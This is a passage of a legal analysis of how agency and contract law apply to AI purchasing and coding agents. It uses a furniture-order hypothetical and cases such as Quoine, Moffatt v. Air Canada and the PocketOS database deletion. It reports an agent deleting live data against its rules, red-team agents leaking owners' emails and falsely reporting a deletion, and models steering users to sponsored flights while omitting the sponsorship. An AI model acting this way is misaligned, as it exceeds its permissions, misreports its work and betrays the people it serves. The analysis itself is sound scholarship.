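The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals more directly with software run by someone else. Under Article 7, any attribution procedure the parties have agreed applies first. Without one, an automated system's action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose", and attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors that include who deployed the system, who controlled its operation and who benefited. Brightdesk had a good deal of control, but Hale put the software to work and wanted the chairs, so the order is probably attributable to Hale. Article 7 does not affect any claim that Hale has against Brightdesk.

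The model law has no force until a country enacts it, but businesses can settle some of these questions by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### Orders placed by mistake

UETA's comments give the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets, but whose own computer system changes the number to 1,000 on the way to the seller. Section 10 covers this kind of change, and also a buyer who types 1,000 by accident. Hale's case is harder to fit under Section 10, because Hale's employee typed no number and the software chose 1,000 before sending anything to Tolland. Section 10 applies only to changes and errors in transmissions between the parties, and leaves other mistakes to general contract law.

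| Rule | When a buyer can escape | Hale's position |
|---|---|---|
| UETA section 10(1) | The parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and the seller failed to follow it when doing so would have revealed the error | Possible only if Hale and Tolland had agreed on a check and a court accepts that this was an error in transmission |
| UETA section 10(2) | An individual makes an error while dealing with the seller's program, gets no chance to correct it, reports it promptly, returns the goods and gains nothing from them | Not available, because the employee was using Hale's own software |
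| General American law of mistake | The mistake was basic and serious, the buyer did not bear the risk of it, and either the seller had reason to know or enforcement would be unconscionable | Possible if the size of the order should have alerted Tolland |
| UNCITRAL article 8 | The buyer could not reasonably have expected the order, and the seller knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it | Possible in a country that adopts this optional article |

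Hale's best hope under current American law is the general law of mistake, which would require it to show that it did not take on the risk of this error. Tolland would reply that a company that lets software spend $90,000 without human approval has accepted that the software will sometimes make mistakes. That argument is good if Hale knew the software often misread quantities and kept using it, but weaker if the software had worked reliably for a year and Tolland could see that the new order was ten times the usual size.

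Apparent authority and mistake therefore both raise the question of what Tolland knew or should have suspected, but the burden of proof differs. Tolland would normally have to prove that the software appeared to have authority, while Hale would have to prove that a mistake entitles it to escape the contract. If there is little evidence, the burden of proof could decide the case.

The seller has no way to notice many errors. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the tool buys a pair from Britain for £250. The shop sees an ordinary customer paying the advertised price. The user probably has to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the tool's developer, whose terms will usually disclaim responsibility.

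Sellers can face the same problem. Desai and Riedl imagine a business whose software sells a product for half its value. Customers are used to half-price sales, so a buyer would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*

It is harder to decide what a seller should have suspected if the seller also uses a program. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the orders that kept trading going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which could then no longer retrieve prices from other exchanges.

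B2C2, a trading company, used software to trade the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether on Quoine's exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed most of the software, had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether for it to use when the exchange had few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When orders ran low, the exchange automatically bought ether at about 250 times the market rate for two customers who had been trading with borrowed funds. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

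Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, one party's mistake makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party should have known and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades before they happened.

The majority looked instead at what the programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made. It asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that his offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. It found no mistake that could undo the trades. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, when the absurd price would have been obvious. The majority refused, because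 the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

The reasoning depended on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. An agent built on a language model usually isn't deterministic, and nobody programmed Hale's software to order 1,000 chairs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when such a system makes a contract without human involvement. Corvid's engineers know how their model generally behaves, but they have probably never heard of Hale.

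*Quoine* suggests a possible answer. The court also considered what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made, so a later court could consider what the staff of the business using the AI agent knew by then. But if only actual knowledge counted, a business could protect itself by monitoring its AI agent less closely. Suppose Tolland's system accepts orders automatically and nobody there notices Hale's tenfold jump. Hale might still succeed under a test based on what Tolland should have known. American law and UNCITRAL's article 8 both include such a test.

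UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on state of mind, which could have drawn on how a system was designed and the circumstances in which someone used it. They left the matter to judges.

### Promises and statements by chatbots

Software can also give a customer false information. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount in time. Air Canada refused to pay it, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading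 words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

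The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a legal agent, because companies are often liable for what their agents tell customers. The decision is narrower than some accounts suggest. Moffatt won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract, although the damages roughly equaled the promised discount.

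The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case about a general-purpose AI app. In June 2025 a user asked about a university, and the app gave false information about a campus. When the user objected, the app promised 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in that court. The user sued there for just under 10,000 yuan and lost. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the judgment is final and dates it to January 2026, while Song and Wang date it to December 2025.

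The court held that the AI was not a legal person and so could not "independently make legally binding expressions of intent", Sixth Tone reported. The developer had also not authorised it to speak for the company. Song and Wang add that the company had met its duty of care by using common industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about errors.

Both decisions hold that the software is not a legal person, so its lack of personhood cannot explain why only Air Canada had to pay. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its own services, and the answer about fares was believable. The Hangzhou app offered a stranger a large sum of money during an argument about a campus. An American court could reach the same result as the Hangzhou court without discussing the app's status, by holding that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

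### Whether customers see one entity or two

Mik objects to DeMott's use of apparent authority because the doctrine requires the outsider to see two entities, a principal and someone acting for it. A person who uses a shopping bot on Amazon's website may think they are dealing only with Amazon. The doctrine fits even less well if the software is invisible or if two AI agents deal with each other.

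*Moffatt* supports Mik on this point, since the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website. But the objection does little harm to customers. A customer who sees only Amazon does not need apparent authority, because the customer can say that Amazon itself made the offer. The same is true of Tolland if it received a standard purchase order with Hale's name at the top.

Some software looks like a separate representative. If Tolland had negotiated by email with "Hale's purchasing assistant, powered by Brightdesk", it would have seen two entities, perhaps three. Under apparent authority, a court would then look at what Hale had told Tolland about the assistant, including any limit on its powers. A court that treated the assistant as a tool could consider the same facts when deciding how Tolland should have understood the order.

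DeMott's approach adds more when it is unclear who is using the software. Suppose an online marketplace runs a sales assistant that quotes prices for Hale's furniture, and Hale's website sends customers to it. Hale could say that the marketplace is the user and that the quotes are not Hale's. A customer could answer that Hale had presented the assistant as able to quote its prices. This is an ordinary apparent authority argument, and it doesn't depend on who operates the program. The doctrine is therefore useful when several companies share a tool, though Mik is right that it is often unnecessary when a business uses its own.

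### What an AI agent can be said to know

Agency law also treats a principal as knowing what its agent knows, if the facts matter to the agent's job. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. If a human buyer at Hale reads a warning that the chairs' legs can snap, Hale cannot defend itself by saying that the buyer never told anyone else. The rule stops companies from avoiding knowledge by dividing up their work, and it spares outsiders from proving who told whom.

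Mik reports that DeMott thinks applying the rule to AI could simplify lawsuits in which nobody can easily find out what a system did with its information. But DeMott also sees a danger that the rule could treat a business as knowing everything its software had processed or could have inferred. Mik is wary too, because the rule was made for knowledge in human brains, and information in a neural network is difficult to extract.

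Much depends on where the information is:

- **Messages and documents the agent opened during the task.** These are closest to a letter that a human employee has read, and the system's logs may show exactly what it opened.
- **Records the agent could have opened but did not.** A human agent may have a duty to check some of them. Charging Hale with the contents of every connected database would go much further.
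- **Information the model absorbed in training.** Corvid's model may contain facts about timber, glue and thousands of companies. Hale did not choose those facts and cannot list them, and every other business using the model has the same ones.

A court that wanted to extend the rule to AI could reasonably start with the first group, although the comparison with human agents is imperfect even there. A human buyer who reads a safety warning can recognise its importance and call a manager, while software may open the same warning to find a price and do nothing with the rest of the page.

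A court can resolve some disputes without deciding what software knows. Under section 15 of UETA, a business can receive an electronic message even if no individual is aware of it. The comments compare this to receiving a notice in the mail and never reading it. If a contract gives Hale ten days from receipt to reject the chairs, the period can start when Tolland's message reaches the right system. Receipt does not prove that anyone at Hale knew the message's contents, and that knowledge matters for ratification and some fraud claims.

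A business that deliberately keeps its staff from seeing damaging information may still be treated as knowing it. The Singapore court in *Quoine* repeated the established rule that shutting one's eyes to the obvious can count as actual knowledge. A judge could apply that rule to a manager who sent all safety complaints to an AI agent so that no employee would read them, without finding that the agent knew anything.

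Imputed knowledge could also help Hale. If Tolland used an AI agent to process orders, the agent might have had Hale's earlier orders for 100 chairs and the new order for 1,000 open at the same time. A court that imputed this information to Tolland could find that Tolland had reason to suspect a mistake, even if none of its employees had seen the order.

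## Unclear instructions and the duty to ask

Before ordering 1,000 chairs, Hale's purchasing software could have asked the employee what she meant by "as usual". If a human clerk had placed the order, a court would have considered how the clerk understood those words, whether a reasonable person could have understood them that way, and whether the clerk should have checked before spending $90,000. Lawyers can raise the same questions about software, but software cannot owe Hale a duty to ask, so any such duty has to fall on one of the companies that build, configure or use it.

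### How an agent should read an instruction

Actual authority covers more than the principal's literal words. Section 2.02 of the 2006 Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces, extends it to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". A driver taking a package across the country for someone may buy gasoline at that person's expense, but not a games console. To decide how far a particular instruction goes, a court applying section 2.02 would take these steps:

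1. If the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning governs.
2. If the agent does not know, the court asks how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the words in context. The context includes any circumstances the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty to put the principal's interests first.
3. The agent must also have actually believed that the principal wanted the act. Desai and Riedl quote a comment to the section under which authority is missing if the agent "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed," that it covered the act.
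4. The court judges the agent's understanding as of the moment when the agent decided how to act. If the price of oak chairs halves the next day, an order that was reasonable when the agent placed it remains authorized.

A human clerk at Hale would have trouble at the second step, because the clerk would have notice that the earlier orders were all for 100 chairs. The coming sale is a reason to buy more, so a clerk who ordered 150 could probably defend the decision. An order for 1,000 would need further support, such as a similar order before last year's sale. The clerk's duty to Hale also counts against the larger number, because someone looking after Hale's interests would hesitate before choosing a reading that cost $81,000 more than the alternative.

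The third step matters when a routine act has a hidden effect. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a photographer lets a business manager endorse and deposit checks from magazines. One check has a line printed on the back saying that endorsement releases all claims against the magazine. The manager understands her job as only banking the checks, so she has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims. AI agents often face a similar problem, for instance when a website requires buyers to tick a box accepting its terms before they can complete a purchase.

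A principal can give an agent broad or narrow discretion. Desai and Riedl cite another comment for the rule that a principal who gives broad discretion must accept the agent's reasonable acts, even if the principal later regrets giving that discretion.

### When a reasonable guess protects the agent

The leading English case on ambiguous orders is *Ireland v Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and told them 50 tons more or less would not matter if it helped them get a suitable ship. They bought and shipped about 400 tons. Livingston refused the sugar, saying he had ordered a single lot of roughly the full amount. The agents lost in the court below but won in the House of Lords. A principal whose order has two possible meanings cannot disown an agent who honestly and reasonably acts on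 one of them.

American courts follow the same rule. In *Smith v. Union Savings & Loan Ass'n* (Colorado Supreme Court, 1935), a Wyoming lender used B. T. Smith's company in Colorado to find borrowers. The lender approved a $3,000 loan to May Ball on condition that she pay about $500 in "City improvement taxes". Her property had overdue general taxes as well as assessments for paving and a storm sewer, some of which were not yet due, and the lender's figures did not match any sensible combination of them. Smith wrote back that he would pay the overdue taxes and the assessments that fell due in 1931. Nobody corrected him, and he paid $557.96 on that basis, leaving the later installments unpaid.

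After the borrower defaulted, the lender sued Smith and his company for $427.62, claiming that they had disobeyed instructions. The trial judge directed the jury to find for the lender. The Supreme Court reversed and left the loss with the lender, because the lender's letters were ambiguous and Smith's reading was reasonable. His reading matched local practice in Colorado, where people did not usually pay off installments early.

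Smith told the lender what he was going to do and gave it several chances to object, which served the same purpose as the direct question he never asked. His case would have been harder if he had chosen an interpretation of the same confused letters and paid the money without writing to anyone.

By the 1980s English judges were less willing to excuse agents who failed to ask about unclear instructions. The Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983) arose from a sale of cloves by Singapore sellers to Indian buyers. The buyers heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and got an Indian court to stop their bank from paying under a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay against specified documents. Another bank then sued in England for the money. The court said that an agent who relies on his own reading of ambiguous instructions must have acted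 reasonably in doing so. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document itself and there is time to ask, he may have to get clarification before acting.

The change partly reflects better communications. A letter from Mauritius took weeks to reach Liverpool when Livingston ordered his sugar, but a bank in 1983 could telephone or send a telex. Neither case requires an agent to ask about every doubt. Asking is part of acting reasonably, and how much of it a court expects depends on how obvious the ambiguity is, how long an answer would take and how much harm a mistake would do.

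### An assistant who cannot ask in time

Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose employer tells her at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office about 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The employer says it is urgent and picks up the phone before she can ask anything. She can send it by FedEx for $150, UPS for $100 or the Postal Service for $75, and she chooses FedEx.

They conclude that she probably had implied authority to use the most expensive service, because the job was urgent, nobody had set a price limit and FedEx was an ordinary choice. That seems right, but it depends on the amounts. She could have wasted at most $75, and interrupting the call to ask might have annoyed her employer more than the expense. If the only courier left had charged $3,000, she should have passed her employer a note.

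Later in the article, they give the same job to an AI agent, which also picks FedEx and reports the choice afterwards. They propose that the agent explain its plan before doing anything irreversible, so that the user can add a price limit or correct a misunderstanding. Smith did much the same in his letters to the lender. The confirmation message in their example gives a delivery time of before 10:00 a.m., which could be an hour after the deadline. A user who read it before the package left could still choose another service.

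An explanation does less good if nobody reads it. Smith wrote to people who were handling the loan and had reason to study his letters. A Hale employee who receives forty automated summaries a day has not agreed to a purchase just because she didn't object to the summary that mentioned it.

### Why an AI agent might not ask

Many lawyers and computer scientists doubt that AI agents can consult their principals in the way the law expects. Cheong and colleagues argue that an agent's duties assume someone who can recognize the limits of their knowledge and choose to ask. A human agent has reasons to ask, such as keeping a job or avoiding a lawsuit, but someone else has to make an AI agent cautious through training or instructions.

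An AI agent that can email Tolland can also email the employee who gave it the job to ask about unclear instructions. When it fails to ask, which company is responsible depends on the reason.

**The agent has no channel to the principal.** A program might start the purchasing agent overnight without giving it anyone's address or any tool for sending messages. Its position resembles that of the Mauritius merchants, except that Brightdesk or Hale decided which tools to connect. Such an agent can also often stop and leave the order unfinished for someone to find in the morning. If the sale is two weeks away, waiting a night does Hale almost no harm.

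Sometimes an AI agent cannot ask for clarification because someone has turned that option off. Businesses buy AI agents partly to free employees for other work, and Desai and Riedl note that confirming every action may frustrate users. They suggest more research into when an agent should seek clarification. A human agent whose employer says "use your judgment and don't call me" has wider authority, and the employer bears the cost of reasonable guesses. That instruction still would not authorize an order ten times the usual size. An agent that cannot call can order the usual 100 chairs and leave a note saying that more may be needed.

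**The agent does not notice the ambiguity.** Software may process "as usual" without producing any alternative reading, so it has nothing to ask about. Cheong and colleagues collect several findings that make this likely. Language models tend to express high confidence in wrong answers to open-ended questions. In 2026 Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 leading agents and found that in some cases larger models were worse at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. An agent needs a similar skill to recognize that it lacks a necessary fact. Other experiments found that models miss more of a user's instructions when there are many of them or the conversation is long.

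A human agent gets no protection for overlooking an ambiguity that a reasonable person would have noticed. By the same standard, Brightdesk could not defend itself by saying that the software detected no ambiguity.

**Agents sometimes notice a problem and go ahead anyway.** In 2026 experiments that Cheong and colleagues summarize, Shapira and colleagues recorded an agent complying with a request about files from someone other than its owner, even though it had recognized that it should consult the owner first. In another test, an agent correctly described the risks of leaving background processes running when the testers asked about them in general, but did nothing about the ones it had already started.

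These episodes show that an AI agent can notice a problem and still not stop, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Desai and Riedl point out that users in the same study often needed considerable effort to make an agent do something malicious, and sometimes failed.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent overlooked a problem or ignored it. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but the columnist who received the $31 eggs said it had not consulted him. The agent may not have treated the purchase as significant, or it may have recognized that it was and bought the eggs anyway. Its own explanation would not reliably show which happened because, as Cheong and colleagues report, the reasoning a model writes out does not faithfully record how it reached its answer. Logs showing which checks the software ran would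 be better evidence.

### What a question is worth

The Hale order shows why asking is usually cheaper than guessing when a lot of money is at stake. Suppose Hale has to keep all 1,000 chairs and resells the 900 it did not want at a 30% loss. Those 900 chairs cost $81,000, so Hale loses $24,300. If an instruction this vague has a 5% chance of producing such an order, the expected loss is $1,215, compared with perhaps $20 for interrupting an employee for a few minutes.

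Asking is worth it when the expected loss from a misreading is greater than the cost of the question. Here the question costs $20 and a misreading would cost $24,300, so asking is worth it if the chance of a misreading is above about 0.08%.

| Chance of misreading | Expected loss | Is a $20 question worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,215 | Yes |
| 0.08% | About $20 | It roughly breaks even |
| 0.01% | $2.43 | No |

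An agent can follow this formula perfectly and still make the wrong choice. If it puts the chance of a misreading at 0.01% when the real figure is 5%, it will go ahead without asking. Telling it to be careful with Hale's money will not help much, because it has underestimated the probability by a factor of 500. The evidence of overconfidence suggests this is a realistic problem.

Hale could have a person review any order for more than twice the usual quantity instead of relying on the agent's estimate. Ordinary orders for 100 chairs would go through without interruption. The payment system could enforce the rule.

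Desai and Riedl distinguish between asking for clarification at the start of a task and asking for confirmation before carrying it out. The distinction matters when an agent is overconfident, because the agent can ask "How many chairs do you want?" only if it notices that the number is missing. A spending limit can automatically trigger a request to approve 1,000 chairs for $90,000, so the employee would see the mistake even though the agent had missed it.

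The $20 figure applies only if the employee reads the question. If Hale places 200 orders a month and requires approval for all of them, the questions cost $4,000 a month, and most concern orders that nobody would dispute. The employee may soon approve orders without reading the questions. A limit that stops only three or four unusual orders a month for approval costs less and is more likely to catch an order that someone would dispute.

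Companies can also reduce the loss from a wrong guess. If Tolland let customers cancel within 24 hours at no charge and someone at Hale read the order confirmations each morning, an order for 1,000 chairs would do little damage. The software would then need to ask less often, even if it were just as likely to guess wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and vehicles. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published the main account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, within days. The agent was a product of the software company Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway.

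The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens were not limited to particular tasks, so this one could also delete data. The agent sent one command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored in the same volume.

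The next day was a Saturday, and customers arrived at rental businesses to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed in the system. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct their records from payments, calendars and emails. The newest backup he could restore at that point was three months old.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted a rule against guessing and wrote that it had broken that rule. It wrote that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it "should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution". It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requests them. Crane says these rules were consistent with the standing instructions from both Cursor and PocketOS.

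The text that Crane calls a confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted, as are other explanations that models write. The better evidence is the command, which shows that the agent deleted the volume, and the absence of any request for approval beforehand.

PocketOS differs from the Hale case because nobody gave the agent an ambiguous instruction to delete anything. The agent's mistake was mainly a factual one about which data the volume contained. A human contractor would still have had no actual authority for the deletion, because it was not necessary or incidental to a routine job in the test system and the rules forbade it. Uncertainty about the volume's contents was another reason to ask, just as the photographer's manager should have asked about the words on the back of the check if she had noticed them.

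Railway later recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but that the agent had used an older route where deletions took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to that route too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* took the post as an admission of some blame.

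Railway's change gives a human two days to notice what an AI agent has done, but it does not make the agent more likely to ask. Crane wanted Railway to go further and require a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the customer. Crane argued that written rules for a model are "advisory, not enforcing", and what happened at PocketOS supports this. The agent had instructions not to do what it did, and no other part of the system stopped it.

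### Who bears a wrong guess

If a human agent's guess was reasonable, the principal bears the loss, as the lender did in *Smith*. If the guess was unreasonable, the agent may have to compensate the principal. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who has a $100 limit for overnight delivery, spends $150, and owes the principal the extra $50.

Hale cannot recover anything from its purchasing software, so if it has to pay Tolland, it bears the loss at first, however unreasonable the software's reading was. How reasonable the reading was matters when Hale tries to pass the loss on. If the software ordered 150 chairs, Hale would have little basis for a claim, because a careful human might have done the same. An order for 1,000 is good evidence that something was wrong with the product or with the way Hale had set it up.

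Hale's claim is simplest if Brightdesk is Hale's legal agent. Brightdesk, a company with staff who could have phoned Hale to ask, would then have received the ambiguous instruction, and the ordinary rule would apply to it directly. It could not defend itself by saying that its software failed to detect the ambiguity, just as a broker could not blame an inattentive trainee.

If Brightdesk only supplied a tool, Hale would have to rely on the contract or prove that Brightdesk had been careless. Cheong and colleagues describe how, for AI, a standard for judging an agent's conduct becomes a "design specification" that the principal or provider must build in beforehand. A duty to ask about ambiguous instructions would then become a duty to give the software a way to ask and to make sure it does so when a mistake would be expensive. A court could reach that result under existing negligence rules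 by finding that a reasonable vendor would offer an approval step in software that can spend $90,000. That would be a new application of those rules, and the vendor's contract may well disclaim responsibility for errors.

The reason the agent did not ask would help to decide who should pay:

| Why the agent did not ask | Who has the most to answer for |
|---|---|
| It had no channel | The vendor if the product offered none, or the deployer if it failed to connect one |
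| Someone switched the channel off | Whoever switched it off, usually the deployer |
| It did not notice the ambiguity | The vendor if it offered no automatic limit, or the deployer if it chose not to set one |
| It noticed and went ahead | The vendor, especially if it had advertised that the agent would stop |

Corvid, the model's developer, is harder to hold liable. Its training may have made the model too confident, but Corvid did not know what the model would be buying or how much Hale could afford to lose. Brightdesk knew it was building a purchasing agent and could have added a limit that did not depend on the model's judgment.

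Advertising could matter a good deal, because a customer who relied on a vendor's safety claims has a better argument than one who was promised nothing. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails can stop commands that might destroy live systems, and says that Cursor's published advice emphasized human approval for sensitive operations. Cursor could reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, but Crane says that Railway never warned customers how powerful its tokens were.

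A deployer may owe a similar duty to its own customers. The rental businesses had not chosen the coding agent and could not have told it to stop, so they would naturally hold PocketOS responsible. Hale has a weaker complaint about its own loss. If Brightdesk's product came with an approval step for large orders and a Hale manager turned it off to save time, Hale will probably have to bear the $24,300 loss.

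## The duties an agent owes and what enforces them

A human buyer who joins Hale Furniture owes it certain duties even if her contract doesn't list them. She must not take secret commissions, and she must tell Hale what it would want to know, do the job competently and follow lawful instructions. Sections 8.01 to 8.11 of the 2006 Restatement set out these duties, and a buyer who breaks one may have to compensate Hale or hand over her profit. Hale's purchasing software cannot owe Hale anything, and Brightdesk owes these duties only if it is Hale's legal agent.

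The duties still help show what Hale gives up when software replaces a clerk. Cheong and colleagues examine loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience and conclude that AI agents cannot fulfil any of them. The experiments they cite support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

### Loyalty

Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Later sections specifically prohibit an agent from profiting secretly from the position, acting for the other side of a deal, competing with the principal or using the principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. A buyer who took $2,000 from Tolland for placing an order would have to give the money to Hale, even if Tolland's price was the best on offer. Hale could consent to the payment, but under section 8.06 the buyer would first have to disclose the important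 facts.

This duty assumes that an agent can keep other people's interests out of the decision. According to Cheong and colleagues, an AI agent cannot, because its developer and vendor shape its choices before the principal gives any instruction. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides their main evidence. It tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants, with standing instructions that suggested, but did not require, favoring airlines that paid the travel company a commission. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

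Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of well-off customers and 49% of poorer ones. In another test, the customer asked for a particular flight that was not sponsored, and every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about either flight. But when the models mentioned the alternative, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

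These results are weaker evidence about loyalty than they seem, because the assistant worked for the travel company. A sofa salesperson who recommends the expensive sofa breaches no fiduciary duty to the customer, but must not deceive them. Hale, by contrast, pays Brightdesk for an agent that buys on Hale's behalf. If Brightdesk hid a similar suggestion in its standing instructions and collected a commission from Tolland, the arrangement would closely resemble the buyer's secret $2,000.

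Wu and colleagues also set the commission at 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. A broker motivated by commission would push the sponsored flight harder at 20% than at 1%. The models did not respond consistently to the size of the commission, and were influenced more by how much the extra cost would matter to the customer. Some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have increased the rate. Even so, the results look more like software following a hint than an agent seeking a reward.

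This result fits Lior's argument that the danger with AI agents is excessive loyalty to the principal, because software has no interests of its own. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of Cheong and colleagues' article, rejects the idea that AI agents are more loyal than people. It accepts that software has no self-interest but points out that trainers, hosts, vendors and users all impose rules on it. The two views mostly concern different situations. The danger Lior describes is greatest when a single company controls everything the software does and other people bear the harm. Cheong and colleagues are worried about a user like Hale, who controls only a small part of what the software does.

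Cheong and colleagues also warn that an AI agent loyal only to its user might become an "AI henchman" that ignores safety rules. But legal loyalty has never required an agent to commit crimes for the principal, so if Corvid trains its model to refuse to help with fraud, Hale loses nothing that a loyal human clerk would have provided. A rule that favours suppliers who pay Brightdesk, however, takes something from Hale that loyalty would have protected. Cheong and colleagues are therefore too quick to assume that every rule a provider imposes divides the agent's loyalty.

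A conflict can also arise without a hidden payment. Kolt raises the case of one company running the AI agents on both sides of a sale. Brightdesk would be in that position if Tolland also used a Brightdesk agent to set its prices. A human intermediary in the same position would normally need the consent of both businesses, but Kolt doubts that a popular provider could get specific, informed consent from thousands or millions of principals.

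Telling users about a conflict may not protect them much either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people in total chose a book from an online catalogue, a fifth of which was secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI model tried to persuade them, compared with 22.4% when they used an ordinary search engine that gave sponsored books better placement. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the persuasion. A professional buyer spending company money might be more careful than someone picking a book, but the result counts against a rule that relies on disclosure.

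Users may also be able to protect themselves. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all twelve models tested, though not when the sponsored product was itself harmful. Hale could add such a request to every order, but it would have to know that it needed one.

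### Keeping the principal's secrets

An agent's duty of loyalty also covers confidential information. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual computers, then asked twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher, who did not own the agent he was dealing with, told it he had an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent sent him a file of 124 records, each with a sender, subject and ID number. When he asked for the contents, it sent him the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.

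Cheong and colleagues write that the 124 emails contained Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records, but this combines two tests. In the second, the researchers planted such details in another agent's mailbox. The agent refused when an outsider asked for the Social Security number directly, but revealed it, along with the bank and medical details, when he asked for the full email. A human assistant who did this would have protected the number only against direct requests.

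Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often agents leak information. Their agents also refused some requests, including one to help fake the sender of an email. Another agent became suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address while refusing. These episodes are enough to show that Hale should not give a purchasing agent a mailbox full of payroll records and rely on its discretion.

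### Disclosure

Under section 8.11, an agent must make a reasonable effort to inform the principal of facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the agent's job. A clerk who learns that Tolland is going bankrupt has to tell Hale. The duty assumes that an agent knows what it has done, how sure it is and roughly what the work will cost.

Agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes gave false reports of what they had done. A researcher who was not the owner asked one agent to delete an email containing a made-up password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher pressed it several times, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the password was gone. The owner then found the email still in the account on the provider's website. If Hale's software had tried to cancel the extra 900 chairs, a similar mistake might have removed the order from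 Hale's records while Tolland kept cutting timber.

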